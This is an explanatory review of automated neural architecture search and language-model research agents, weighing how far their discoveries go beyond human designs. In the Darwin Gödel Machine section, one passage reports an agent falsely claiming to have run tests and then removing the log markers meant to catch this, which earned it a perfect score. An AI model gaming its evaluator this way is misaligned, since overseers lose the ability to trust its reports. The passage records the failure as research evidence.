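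Hill climbing failed at first on the DARTS space, which contains about 10^18 architectures. In the 2020 paper, the architecture found by hill climbing had a test error of 3.49 per cent, compared with 3.29 for random search and 2.68 for DARTS itself. The search's 100 training runs did not cover even one full step, so it had not necessarily reached a local optimum.

The 2021 version of the paper reached a different conclusion. It used a *surrogate*, a model that predicts an architecture's score without training the architecture. When noise was removed from the surrogate, hill climbing did better than the other methods. This suggests that hill climbing failed earlier because each test took so much computation. But a surrogate may be smoother than the real scores, so the real DARTS landscape could still contain more local optima.

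A *local optima network* is a map of how local optima relate to each other. Each point is a local optimum, and a line joins two of them if a small disturbance followed by a new climb can lead from one to the other. In 2022, Isak Potgieter, Christopher Cleghorn and Anna Bosman drew these maps for simple neural networks with up to three layers of up to ten units. On every dataset but one, the local optima formed a single *funnel*, in which repeated disturbances and climbs tend to lead to the same best region. In such a landscape, Hansen and Mladenović's advice to search near a good local optimum works better than restarting at random. But the maps cover only about a thousand tiny networks, and nobody can draw a complete one for a space as large as DARTS's.

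These studies show that local optima are a modest obstacle in small, carefully designed spaces. They can't show whether search discovers anything new, because researchers must train every architecture in a space before they can map it completely.

### From basic operations to known methods

In 2020 Esteban Real, Chen Liang, David So and Quoc Le tried to remove as much human design as possible in AutoML-Zero. Each candidate was a short program with three parts, one to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from examples. All three parts began empty. Evolution inserted, removed and altered instructions built from about 65 basic mathematical operations, such as adding two numbers or multiplying two matrices.

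The search rediscovered linear regression on simple tasks, and it rediscovered a two-layer neural network trained by gradient descent on harder ones. In a longer run on small image tasks, it added several techniques that people already used, including adding noise to the inputs, scaling the gradients and averaging the weights over time. The best program got about 84 per cent of test images right when choosing between two classes, compared with 82 per cent for a hand-designed two-layer network and 78 per cent for a linear method.

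AutoML-Zero is good evidence that a search can reach sophisticated methods without being given them as options. But everything important it found was already in the literature, so it is poor evidence that search can exceed its designers' knowledge. Acceptable programs are also rarer in a more general space. Even on simple tasks, as few as one in 10^12 was acceptable, so the search had to test an enormous number of programs to rediscover known methods. The designers had still helped by including matrix operations and separating prediction from learning.

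### Improving what people had built

In 2021 David So and colleagues started with a working architecture, the Transformer, and used evolutionary search to edit its program. The search produced Primer, and two of the changes accounted for most of the improvement.

Primer squares the output of the network's ReLU units, so inputs of −1, 2 and 3 produce 0, 4 and 9 instead of 0, 2 and 3. It also adds a *depthwise convolution* to the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a text. The convolution mixes each number in a layer with the corresponding numbers at the two preceding positions. In one comparison of models with about 500 million weights, Primer matched a standard Transformer's performance using roughly a quarter of the training computation.

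Later developers adopted the changes unevenly. Nvidia used squared ReLU in its Nemotron-4 language models in 2024, and several other designs use it too. Many leading models instead use SwiGLU, which Noam Shazeer devised by hand in 2020. Short depthwise convolutions are common in linear attention and related layers, but researchers had combined convolution with attention before Primer, so it is hard to say how much the search contributed to their use.

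Powers of ReLU also appeared in earlier research, and a programmer can write either change in a few lines. Primer's designers could therefore have written down its architecture without a search. But before testing, they had no way to know that these two changes would help more than thousands of equally simple ones. The search found a combination of known components that works well.

Lion came from a search for an *optimizer*, the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights. Xiangning Chen and colleagues (2023) started evolution from AdamW, the most widely used optimizer, and then simplified the winning program. For each weight, Lion uses the current gradient *g* and a running average *m* of past gradients. Apart from a term that gradually shrinks the weights, the rule is:

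1. Change the weight by −*η* × sign(0.9*m* + 0.1*g*), where *η* is the step size.
2. Replace *m* with 0.99*m* + 0.01*g*.

Every weight therefore moves by the same amount, up or down. Lion saves memory because it needs only one running average for each weight, while AdamW needs two. The starting point mattered a lot, since none of two million random programs from the same space was as good as AdamW.

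The nearest earlier method, which Jeremy Bernstein and colleagues studied in 2018, also uses the sign of an averaged gradient. Lion differs by mixing the gradients in one proportion for the step and another for the memory. Chen and colleagues reported large savings in compute on some image tasks and smaller gains on language. When Rosie Zhao and colleagues compared optimizers for training language models in 2024, Lion and Adam (the method on which AdamW is based) did about equally well. Lion is new and useful, but it differs only slightly from what people already knew.

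### A learning rule that nobody wrote

In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a reinforcement-learning rule that more plausibly exceeds its designers' knowledge. Under a hand-written rule, a program learns to predict a defined quantity, usually its future reward, and uses the predictions to choose better actions. Oh and colleagues gave each program extra outputs with no defined meaning. A second network, the *meta-network*, received the program's actions and rewards and set targets for the program's choices and predictions.

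Many copies of the program learned to play 57 Atari video games by moving towards these targets. As they learned, gradient descent adjusted the meta-network so that the programs it trained would earn more reward. The resulting rule outperformed the published hand-designed rules on the Atari games. It also outperformed them on ProcGen, a collection of games not used in the search, so it generalized beyond Atari.

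The researchers found that some of the undefined outputs had come to predict significant events, such as large rewards in the near future, although nobody had programmed them to. The rule consists of a network's weights, so it has no short formula like Lion's. Researchers had spent decades designing rules for the same purpose, so they probably could not have specified this one with the knowledge they had.

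People still supplied a lot of structure. They decided that the rule should work by setting targets, kept some conventional predictions alongside the undefined ones, and chose the games. Unlike NAS, the search adjusted the meta-network's weights by gradient descent, which provides much more information per test than a score for a whole architecture. The result is therefore stronger evidence about learned solutions than about architecture search.

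### A language model draws the search space

In the architecture searches described so far, people wrote the list of options. Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, used a language model for this instead. In their system, AgentNAS, the model defines a limited space, which a conventional method then searches. Some other agents write architectures freely as code throughout a search.

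The language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the main experiments, first proposes up to eight architectures at a time, each with a training procedure. It is given their scores and proposes more, for up to 160 tests. The best result becomes the *seed*. The model then turns the seed into a template with up to 20 slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each slot, giving up to 8^20 (about 10^18) combinations. Regularized evolution searches these with up to 160 further tests.

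Jeong and colleagues tested AgentNAS on 17 fairly small tasks, including image recognition and predicting the result of a chess game from a position. It beat the best published baseline on 11 of them. The language model's seed had done so on 10 before the conventional search began.

They repeated six of the tasks ten times to measure what that search added. The table gives average errors on test data.

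| Task | Seed | After the conventional search |
|---|---|---|
| Images on a sphere (Spherical) | 47.4% | 45.2% |
| Tiled photographs (CIFARTile) | 10.3% | 9.1% |
| Chess results (Chesseract) | 36.6% | 34.6% |
| Hand gestures (NinaPro) | 8.1% | 8.2% |
| Fluid flow (Darcy Flow) | 0.57% | 0.66% |
| Identifying languages (Language) | 1.6% | 2.1% |

The gains on the first three tasks are statistically significant by the usual test, but only the chess gain remains significant after a strict correction for testing six tasks at once. On NinaPro and Language, the search improved the score it used for selection but not the error on new data. The language model's own search had the same problem in one run on Language, where the first architecture it proposed had a test error of 0.32 per cent and the one it selected after 160 tests had 0.85 per cent.

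The choice of space mattered much more than the choice of search method, which made little difference. In the same space, random search and regularized evolution each did better on three of the six tasks. On CIFARTile, random search reached an error of 11.3 per cent after 160 tests in the language model's space, but 69.1 per cent after 1,000 tests in einspace, a far more general space built from basic operations.

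Part of that gap could come from better training procedures, so Jeong and colleagues retrained AgentNAS's final architectures with einspace's procedure. The retrained architectures still beat those evolution had found in einspace on four of six tasks, including CIFARTile, where their error was 18 per cent, compared with 37 per cent. At these budgets, the evidence favours Brooks. A space full of knowledge about architectures helps more than a better search method or than extra tests in a general space. Sutton's claim is about the long run, when computation becomes far cheaper, so 1,000 small training runs can't test it.

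The knowledge in AgentNAS's space comes mainly from the published literature. Jeong and colleagues tried three Claude models on Darcy Flow, and all three proposed versions of the Fourier Neural Operator, an architecture already developed for such equations. On the chess task, the search added familiar components such as gates and small convolutions. The search could use only what the language model had put in the slots. On Darcy Flow, it improved the seed from Claude Opus 4.6, whose space included a simpler way to process each frequency. It found no such improvement in Sonnet's space, where every alternative kept the seed's method.

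The model did more than look up a solution for each task. On seven of the 17 tasks, it received only the shapes of the inputs and outputs and the scoring rule. It could examine the data, but it correctly identified the subject only for chess. It still produced strong seeds, so it could apply published ideas to data that it did not recognise. Jeong and colleagues didn't have to know those ideas, since they used the same prompts for every task. But designer knowledge includes the available literature, and by that standard people already had most of the ideas the model combined. The training runs showed which combinations worked on each task.

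## What language-model agents have found

AgentNAS used a language model to list the options, and a conventional search then chose among them. In other systems, the model writes every candidate as code, without a predefined list of components. The search space then includes any program that runs and fits the training setup, and a single step can change one constant or replace a whole layer.

The model also has a prior from its training on code and papers that people wrote, so its edits resemble changes that engineers make. This helps a great deal in a search space as general as AutoML-Zero's, where acceptable programs are extremely rare.

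But a language model may explore only a small part of an unlimited search space, partly because its prior narrows the search. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) reports that current models struggle to write complex architectures that work, and that their proposals often repeat a few patterns from their training data. In its proposed remedy, a program extracts modules from existing source code and arranges them in a tree, an algorithm chooses the broad direction of each change, and the model settles only the remaining details. Jeong and colleagues point out that each proposal is also close to an independent sample, so the model doesn't systematically test how several choices interact.

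### How ASI-Arch works

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system that designs layers for language models. The first version of the paper compared the system's discoveries to AlphaGo's move 37, which surprised professional Go players in 2016. A 2026 revision added repeat runs with newer models.

The search started from DeltaNet, a form of linear attention. Standard attention compares each token (a word or part of a word) with all the earlier ones. DeltaNet instead keeps a memory of fixed size, a matrix *S*, and updates it at every token:

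*S*_new = *S* + *β*(*v* − *Sk*)*k*ᵀ

Here *k* is a key, *v* is the value to store under it, and *β* sets the strength of the update. *Sk* is what the memory currently returns for that key. If *k* has length 1 and *β* is 1, the updated memory returns exactly *v* for that key instead of the old value.

ASI-Arch has four modules, which Xu and colleagues call the Researcher, the Engineer, the Analyzer and the Experience Repository. Each round goes as follows:

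1. The Researcher takes one of the ten best architectures so far as a parent, and four of the next forty as further examples. It writes the code for a new layer and a rationale for it.
2. A language model compares the rationale with the five most similar earlier ones and rejects near-copies. Further checks look for faults in the code, such as letting the network see future tokens.
3. The Engineer trains the network and sends any error messages to a debugging agent. It stops runs that are more than twice as slow as DeltaNet or whose error is suspiciously low.
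4. The Analyzer compares the result with those of related architectures and writes a summary, which the Experience Repository stores.

The repository also holds about 150 notes that the researchers drew from roughly 100 papers on linear attention. The Researcher agent receives the three notes that best match the weaknesses the Analyzer found.

The score that decides which architectures become parents is

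Fitness = ⅓ [*σ*(improvement in training error) + *σ*(improvement on benchmarks) + judge's score],

where *σ* is an S-shaped function that squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1. The judge is a language model that rates novelty, efficiency, complexity and elegance from 1 to 10, which the program rescales to run from 0 to 1. Xu and colleagues told it to treat DeltaNet as a 5 and Gated DeltaNet, a later human design whose memory can also fade, as a 10. An architecture that the judge considers as good as Gated DeltaNet therefore gains 0.19 in fitness over one that it considers equal to DeltaNet, whatever the experiments show.

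The judge's influence grew during the search because, after about 900 experiments, most parents were so far ahead of DeltaNet that *σ* turned further improvements into tiny differences. Xu and colleagues intended this, to make the search explore varied designs instead of chasing one measure. The judge's ratings kept rising to the end, which could mean that the designs became better or only that they better matched what the judge rates highly. The benchmark results at larger sizes are a more independent test, because the judge does not affect them.

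### A gain of 0.97 points

ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments on networks with 20 million weights. Of these, 1,350 produced designs that beat DeltaNet and passed the other filters. The researchers retrained about 150 of these designs with 340 million weights and report that 105 were better than any earlier design in that comparison. The full list of results at this size includes two human designs, DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet.

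The number of winners rose almost linearly with the number of experiments, which Xu and colleagues take as evidence that more computation reliably brings more discoveries. But the count would also rise linearly if a constant share of candidates beat a fixed baseline, even if the best candidate never improved.

Five of the 105 went on to a final test at 1.3 billion weights. The table gives their average accuracy in per cent.

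| Architecture | Eight benchmarks used in the search | Six new benchmarks | All 14 | Gain over DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 | |
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 | −0.58 |
| Mamba2 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 | +0.34 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 | +0.97 |
| HierGateNet | 56.59 | 45.40 | 51.79 | +0.75 |
| ContentSharpRouter | 56.44 | 45.19 | 51.61 | +0.57 |
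| PathGateFusionNet | 56.62 | 44.63 | 51.48 | +0.44 |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | 55.74 | 44.93 | 51.11 | +0.07 |

The best architecture, FusionGatedFIRNet, scored 0.97 points higher than DeltaNet, or about one more right answer in every hundred questions. That is nearly three times the gain of Mamba2, which people also designed. Most of the improvement came from the benchmarks that guided the search, where FusionGatedFIRNet gained 1.52 points, compared with 0.25 on the new ones.

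The table has one figure for each architecture and no margins of error, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain is luck. If five equally good architectures each had a random error with a standard deviation of half a point, the top scorer would on average appear 0.58 points better than it is. One of the new benchmarks seems to have only 120 questions, since its scores differ by multiples of 0.83 points.

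Gated DeltaNet's result is another reason for caution. Its designers introduced it in 2024 as an improvement on Mamba2, but here it scores 0.92 points below Mamba2 and also below DeltaNet. If a different training setup can reverse a published ranking by that much, it might also eliminate a lead of 0.97 points. DeltaNet, which Imanol Schlag and colleagues introduced in 2021, is also a modest baseline. Mamba2, a 2024 design and the strongest of the three human designs here, is only 0.63 points behind the winner.

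It is slightly unclear how many tokens the networks trained on. The revised ASI-Arch paper gives 15 billion, which agrees with its reported number of steps and batch size. *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, reports the same scores but gives 100 billion.

The new architectures also require more computation, although linear attention is meant to reduce it. The researchers found that the new architectures trained 18 to 32 per cent more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42 to 99 per cent more memory. In the same time, DeltaNet could have trained on 21 to 48 per cent more text, which might have closed some of the gap.

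Scores from small networks also predicted scores from larger ones poorly. Of the 105 architectures, the one with the best benchmark score at 20 million weights (40.69) scored 43.38 at 340 million. The one with the best score at 340 million (44.58) scored only 37.03 at 20 million. The researchers used 500 questions per benchmark at the smaller size, so each benchmark score had a random error of about two points. A search limited to tests like these will discard some of its best architectures.

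### Where the ideas came from

FusionGatedFIRNet sends its input along several parallel paths, including short-range filters and DeltaNet's memory. A *gate*, a number that the network calculates from the input, controls how much each path contributes. In most designs of this kind, the gates must add up to 1, so one path can gain weight only if another loses it. FusionGatedFIRNet gives each path an independent gate. The other four finalists also combine several paths, using various kinds of gates.

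The best designs relied more than the others on gates and convolutions, which were established parts of language models before the search. The other designs more often included exotic ideas, such as mechanisms borrowed from physics.

Xu and colleagues asked a language model to judge whether each component came from the notes from human papers, the system's analysis of its own experiments, or the model's own invention.

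| Source of the idea | All 1,773 architectures | The best 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Human literature | 51.7% | 48.6% |
| The system's own experiments | 38.2% | 44.8% |
| The model's own invention | 10.1% | 6.6% |

The best designs drew more on experimental results and less on invention. These results were new to both the designers and the literature, so nearly half of the ideas in the best designs at least responded to something new. However, a language model can only infer an idea's origin from the text that accompanies the code, and the Researcher had an incentive to cite its notes. An "invention" may also be something the Researcher saw during training. The true share of ideas absent from the human literature could therefore be well below 6.6 per cent.

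The notes worked about as well when GPT-5.5 compiled them as when people did. After 120 results, the best score was 2.55 with GPT-5.5's notes and 2.52 with the handmade notes, a smaller difference than the one between two runs with the handmade notes. But the content of both collections came from published papers.

An experiment in *ASI-Evolve* suggests that such notes mainly save time. Xu and colleagues ran their system three times with notes and three times without on a geometry puzzle, placing 26 circles in a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Without notes, the system spent much longer at low scores, then improved quickly and kept improving. The slow start hardly matters in this puzzle because testing an arrangement takes almost no computation, but an architecture search with a limited number of training runs might never get past it.

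The ASI-Arch researchers also turned patterns from the 105 designs into general rules and applied them to three other families of models. Average accuracy at 340 million weights rose by 0.35 points for Mamba2, 0.14 for HGRN2 and 2.05 for GLA. GLA had the lowest accuracy to begin with, and its improved version still scored slightly below the unmodified Mamba2 and HGRN2. The rules seem to help a model match other good designs more than surpass them.

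### Ten thousand experiments on dashcam videos

In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, Li (2026) argues against the common suspicion that agents mostly adjust numerical settings, such as the size of the training steps, and leave the architecture alone. Li's evidence is 10,469 experiments that two language models, Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran over 27 days. The task was to recognise collisions in 1,500 dashcam videos, scored by *average precision*, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a program ranks collisions above harmless clips.

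Each design used a *backbone*, a large network that others had already trained to describe images or video. A smaller network, the *encoder*, learned to interpret the sequence of descriptions. The agents could choose among six backbones, five encoders and four ways of summarising the output, which makes 120 architectures. The other yes/no and multiple-choice settings brought the total to 108,000 combinations. The agents were therefore mostly searching a fixed list, although language models allow a freer search.

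Li attributes 94 per cent of the variation in scores to the choice of backbone and encoder. This is the share of the variation that lies between groups, rather than within them, when the experiments are grouped by these two choices. When Li took ten experiments from every group, the share fell to 50 per cent. Among experiments that used the best backbone, the choice of encoder explained only 3.5 per cent of the variation, so nearly all of the effect came from the backbone.

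This doesn't settle the question in the paper's title. The calculation shows which choices affected the score, not which ones the agents spent their effort on. Agents that tried each backbone once by luck and then only tuned settings could produce a similar figure. Backbones also differ in both structure and what they have already learned, so choosing one is only partly a choice of architecture.

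The winning combination was V-JEPA 2, a backbone trained on video, with Zipformer, an encoder from speech recognition. Li says that no human had proposed it, which may be true, but both parts were public, and an engineer working with video would have good reason to try a backbone trained on video before one trained on still images. The agents first tried V-JEPA 2 after ten days. They went outside the original design space once, by joining the outputs of three backbones, and the best design of that kind came tenth.

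Li also compared the agents with 172 random configurations. After 50 experiments, the agents' best score was 0.985 and the random search's was 0.965. But Li counts only the agents' experiments after the last of four software bugs was fixed, so their "first" 50 came after more than 7,000 others from which they could learn, while the random search started from nothing. Both scores are also hard to reconcile with the 0.9245 that Li gives as the best result of the whole campaign. A second test, on another company's videos, found that a different backbone worked best, but its 31 experiments were all random, so it did not test the agents.

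The bugs may be the most useful finding. One exposed 8,730 experiments to contaminated test data, and two others made the program silently ignore settings the agents had chosen. The best score jumped each time people fixed one, from about 0.85 to 0.92 in all. The agents had repaired many crashing programs but did not detect that thousands of experiments had tested something other than what the agents had specified.

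### Autoresearch and the charge of tuning

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published autoresearch, a much simpler system. An agent edits one 630-line file that trains a small language model, runs it for a fixed time, and keeps the change if the result improves. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Together these changes cut the training time of a larger model by 11 per cent, which shows that the improvements on the small model were not just luck.

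Critics replied that companies had used automated searches of this kind for years under the name AutoML. Karpathy answered that older architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent can write arbitrary code, look things up on the internet and learn from earlier experiments.

Karpathy and his critics are partly talking about different things. Karpathy is right that an agent can make far more kinds of changes than a search over fixed cells can. The critics are asking what the search found, and an agent with many possible changes can still make small adjustments. The experiments picked out which of many sensible suggestions worked. If 20 of 700 changes survive, those results supply at most about 130 bits of information, as much as 16 typed characters. Nearly everything else in the 20 changes came from the model's prior and the existing code.

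Small adjustments can still add up to an improvement that people had missed. Willison (2026) describes how Tobias Lütke, the head of the e-commerce company Shopify, used a version of autoresearch on Liquid, a program that turns templates into web pages. After about 120 experiments, Liquid ran 53 per cent faster, although hundreds of people had worked on it over 20 years. One change, which any of Liquid's programmers could have written, stored the text of the numbers 0 to 999 in advance so that the program didn't have to produce it each time.

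Liquid also had 974 automated tests, so the agent could tell when a change broke something. An agent with weaker tests can miss such damage. Willison reports that Dan Woods had an agent run 90 experiments to make a very large language model fit on a laptop. The agent stored many of the weights at two bits each and concluded that the quality was indistinguishable from the four-bit version. Woods later found that the two-bit version could not use software tools properly, and he went back to four bits.

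### Exact answers and noisy ones

Some problems, such as finding ways to multiply matrices in fewer steps, allow a perfect check of each proposed solution. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to edit programs and keeps the results in an archive partly modelled on MAP-Elites. Its best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, including matrices of complex numbers, with 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The school method needs 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice gives 7 × 7 = 49 for 4×4 matrices.

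For plain numbers, people already knew methods with 46 multiplications, but those fail when the entries are themselves matrices. Strassen's method and AlphaEvolve's both work in that case, so a program can apply them repeatedly to very large matrices. Anyone can check AlphaEvolve's method by multiplying out the formulas, which would expose any error. Within weeks, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic understood it well enough to publish a version with 48 multiplications that doesn't need complex numbers.

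DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer for about three quarters of them and improved on it for about a fifth. It also sped up code used to train the company's Gemini models, cutting their total training time by 1 per cent. These results are algorithms rather than architectures, but they show what such a search can do when its evaluator is reliable.

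Searches for better training methods also use a language model to propose candidates, but their evaluations are much noisier. In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model revise GRPO, a method that trains a model to reason by comparing several of its answers to the same question. After 64 candidates, the weighted average score on six mathematics tests had risen from 47.8 to 52.5. About 70 per cent of that gain came from the 2025 AIME competition, where the share of problems solved rose from 26.7 to 43.3 per cent, a difference of five problems out of 30. The search also used this average to choose which candidates to build on, so the scores can't show how well the winner would do on problems the search didn't use.

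### Rewriting the program around the model

For an agent, the architecture includes the program that prompts the language model and acts on its replies. Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune (2024) searched over such programs in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*. A language model wrote new agents as short pieces of code, drawing on an archive of earlier agents and their scores. The best agents beat hand-designed ones by 13.6 points on a reading test and 14.4 on a test of school mathematics. They mostly combined known techniques, such as drafting several answers and having the model criticise them from different points of view.

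In the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), Jenny Zhang, Hu, Lu and colleagues let a coding agent rewrite its own program. The system only tests each new version on programming problems, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needed a proof before each change. The underlying language model stays the same. After 80 rounds, the agent solved 50 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, up from 20 per cent.

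The system keeps every agent that still works in an archive, and any of them can become a parent, though better ones are more likely to. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so that each new agent had to build on the latest one, the score reached only about 23 per cent. When they instead kept the archive but had the original agent make all the changes, the score reached about 39 per cent. The archive therefore seems to have mattered more than the agents' growing skill at modifying themselves. One reason is that a bad change in a single line of descent harms every later agent, whereas an archive still holds earlier versions. Each run took about two weeks, so the exact differences come from very few repetitions.

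The improvements included better tools for viewing and editing files, and making several attempts at a problem and choosing among them. Human designers of coding agents had already used similar features. The researchers also tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have run tests, and scored this using markers in the agent's log. In a familiar kind of evaluator failure, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers.

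### Four senses applied to code

These systems write programs, usually with comments and a rationale, so people can read what they find. Unlike the weights that gradient descent produces, the results seldom exceed their designers in the sense of being impossible to understand. They vary more in whether they exceed their designers in the other three senses.

| Result | Not anticipated | Performs better than what people had designed | Designers could not have specified it | Designers cannot understand it afterwards |
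|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASI-Arch's best architecture | Yes, in its details | Possibly, by less than a point | Not shown | No |
| V-JEPA 2 with Zipformer | Perhaps | Not shown | No | No |
| The 20 autoresearch changes | Yes, as a set | Yes | No for a single change, unclear for the set | No |
| AlphaEvolve's matrix method | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the evidence of 56 years | No |
| Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent | Yes, in its details | Yes, compared with its starting agent | Probably not | No |

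Only AlphaEvolve's method is clearly something that people could not have specified beforehand. Mathematicians had known about the problem since 1969 and had strong reasons to solve it. The architectures have no comparable history. Nobody had spent decades trying to combine DeltaNet with independent gates, so the lack of an earlier human design may only mean that nobody had tried. A fair test would give experts the same baseline, benchmarks and 20,000 GPU hours, and compare the results.

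## How language-model searches get stuck

A language-model agent can rewrite a whole program in one step, so few designs have to be local optima for it. Yet these searches often improve quickly and then stall. This has at least three possible causes. The search may keep only changes that help immediately, the model may propose only ideas it learned in training, or the search may settle on a few design ideas and keep varying the details.

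### Keeping only improvements

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) let one agent work for about ten weeks on designing a vision transformer whose attention compares channels (the different features a network computes across an image) instead of positions. The agent ran roughly 100 experiments and used about 2,400 GPU-hours. Most published advice concerns attention between positions, so the agent had no standard recipe to follow.

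In each experiment, the agent changed one thing, trained the network and kept the change only if the result beat the best so far. Safdar and Saadeldin point out that this rule amounts to hill climbing. In the example with three components, it would stop at 000. The agent kept a log of its failures, but it could not build on a design that had scored worse.

The researchers blame this rule for most of the agent's preference for small, safe changes. They attribute the rest to its tendency to avoid bold ideas after some had failed and to stay close to familiar papers.

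Accuracy rose quickly at first, hardly moved for several dozen hypotheses, then rose again. One early idea produced about 80 per cent of the total gain on CIFAR-10. This is weak evidence that the search was trapped, because the agent started from a poor baseline, and the first good change to a poor design usually has the most room to help. Progress can slow in the same way even on a perfectly smooth landscape.

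The recovery is more informative. The underlying model stayed the same, so a better model can't explain it. The recovery came after the researchers gave the agent access to published papers, but they had also begun to require a source or an explicit rationale for every hypothesis, and had allowed the agent to change code. Any of these three changes could have restarted progress. Permission to change code is the simplest explanation, since it let the agent try more kinds of changes.

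The researchers also influenced the search by giving the agent five example directions before the last phase. Its later designs adapted all five. The researchers stopped the programme after 18 more hypotheses, when progress had stalled again around one design.

This was a single run, and nobody repeated it with a different acceptance rule. The Darwin Gödel Machine provides a cleaner comparison. It did much worse when each new agent had to build on the latest one. That rule differed from Safdar and Saadeldin's, but both restrict a search to a single line of descent.

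### Falling back on what the model knows

An ordinary optimisation program adjusts its parameters as results come in, but a language model's weights usually stay fixed during a search, so results affect it only as text in its prompt. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) tested how well models search when their knowledge of the subject can't help much.

The models had to find the lowest point of an unknown function in 50 trials. They received only the allowed range and the results of their earlier guesses. The researchers compared them with CMA-ES, a standard method that makes a random cloud of guesses, then moves and reshapes the cloud according to which guesses did best. The table averages the results of three models. Coverage is the share of the search space that a method's guesses explored.

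| Problems | Wins for the language model | Wins for CMA-ES | Coverage by the language model | Coverage by CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented formulas, two variables | 82 | 18 | 35% | 45% |
| 100 problems based on physical systems, two variables | 40 | 60 | 22% | 71% |
| 48 standard test functions, two variables | 26 | 22 | 26% | 37% |
| 48 standard test functions, five variables | 13 | 35 | 20% | 41% |

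Redko and colleagues conclude that language models search greedily, refining the best point they have found. They say this works on the invented formulas because those have many low points, but fails on the physical problems because the best points there are isolated.

A further test supports the claim that the models search greedily. Given ten random points and their values, the models always made their next guess close to the best of the ten. Asking them to act as Bayesian optimisers, which deliberately test uncertain regions, made no difference.

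The explanation for the invented formulas is less convincing, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro can't have beaten CMA-ES just by following the first good slope it found. It did better than CMA-ES on 89 of the 100 formulas, more than either of the other models did, and it covered 71 per cent of the search space, compared with 45 per cent for CMA-ES.

More exploration doesn't automatically help either. A tree search built around the models covered 96 per cent of the space but lost to the plain models on 87 of the 100 formulas. A hybrid in which the language model could override some of CMA-ES's guesses did better where exploration mattered, beating the plain models by 67 to 33 on the physical problems and by 38 to 10 on the five-variable functions.

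The second part of the study concerned *kernels*, small programs that carry out one operation on a GPU. The researchers made the task less familiar by asking for kernels in TVM IR, which is much rarer in public code than CUDA, the usual language, and by reducing the sizes of the inputs. One matrix multiplication, for example, shrank from 2,048 × 8,192 by 8,192 × 4,096 to 128 × 512 by 512 × 256.

Feedback generally raised the share of CUDA kernels that compiled and gave correct answers, but in TVM IR this share fell with each round. At the unusual sizes, a conventional search called MetaSchedule beat the language-model agent on about 70 per cent of kernels. MetaSchedule makes random changes to a program and decides which versions to time using a small model that it retrains as results arrive.

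TVM IR may be harder than CUDA for reasons other than rarity, so the comparison between languages doesn't isolate the effect of the prior. The result for input sizes is stronger evidence of that effect. Telling the models the size made no measurable difference, and they kept choosing the same generic settings. All the models tested have openly available weights, and the strongest closed models might use feedback better.

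If the same holds for architectures, it seriously limits discovery. A design that nobody could have specified is likely to differ from anything in the training data, so the model's prior will be least useful for finding it, and the search will depend most on feedback.

### Many candidates, few principles

A search can also keep producing new candidates without trying a new idea. *An Important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers* (Ran, Jia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a *candidate*, one particular solution, from a *principle*, the design idea that a family of candidates shares. For example, a kernel that looks up stored text can pad all the data into one large matrix multiplication, or it can split the data into blocks, process them in parallel and merge the results. These are two principles, and dozens of kernels that differ only in block size would all be candidates of the second.

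In *principle-level collapse*, the candidates still change but nearly all of them use the same few principles. The researchers looked for it in three kinds of task: designing molecules, choosing a few points in a network whose average state tracks that of the whole network, and writing GPU kernels. Their test has three conditions:

1. The best result is well short of a known reference solution.
2. Progress has almost stopped with at least 30 per cent of the budget left.
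3. The best candidates use few principles.

Principles are hard to count directly, so the researchers used a substitute for each task. For molecules, the substitute was the *scaffold*, the core of rings and links that stays the same when chemists change the attached groups.

| Task | Well short of the reference | Almost no progress | Few principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | Score below 4.3 (reference 4.70) | Later gains of at most 0.01 | At most 3 effective scaffolds among the best 50 |
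| Network points | Error at least twice the reference | Later error reduction of at most 1% | At most about 32 effective points in the best 50 sets |
| GPU kernels | At least twice as slow as an expert's kernel | Later gains of at most 10% of the remaining gap | At most 2 effective methods among the fastest 10 |

The *effective number* takes account of how often each principle occurs. If *p_i* is the share of candidates that use principle *i*, it is

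*N*_eff = exp(−Σ *p_i* ln *p_i*).

Suppose 50 molecules use two scaffolds. If each scaffold occurs 25 times, the sum is ln 2 and the effective number is 2. If one occurs 49 times and the other once, the sum is −(0.98 ln 0.98 + 0.02 ln 0.02) = 0.098, and the effective number is e^0.098, or about 1.1.

In the main molecule runs, the effective number of scaffolds fell from around 40 to between 1.2 and 2.6. Chemical variety was still moderate at the end by a standard measure, so anyone looking only at the candidates could have missed the narrowing.

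Ran and colleagues found at least some support for collapse in 78.3 per cent of 161 runs, but only 55.3 per cent of the runs met all three conditions. Another 23 per cent fell well short of the reference but showed clear evidence of only one of the other two conditions, and the researchers don't count these as confirmed cases.

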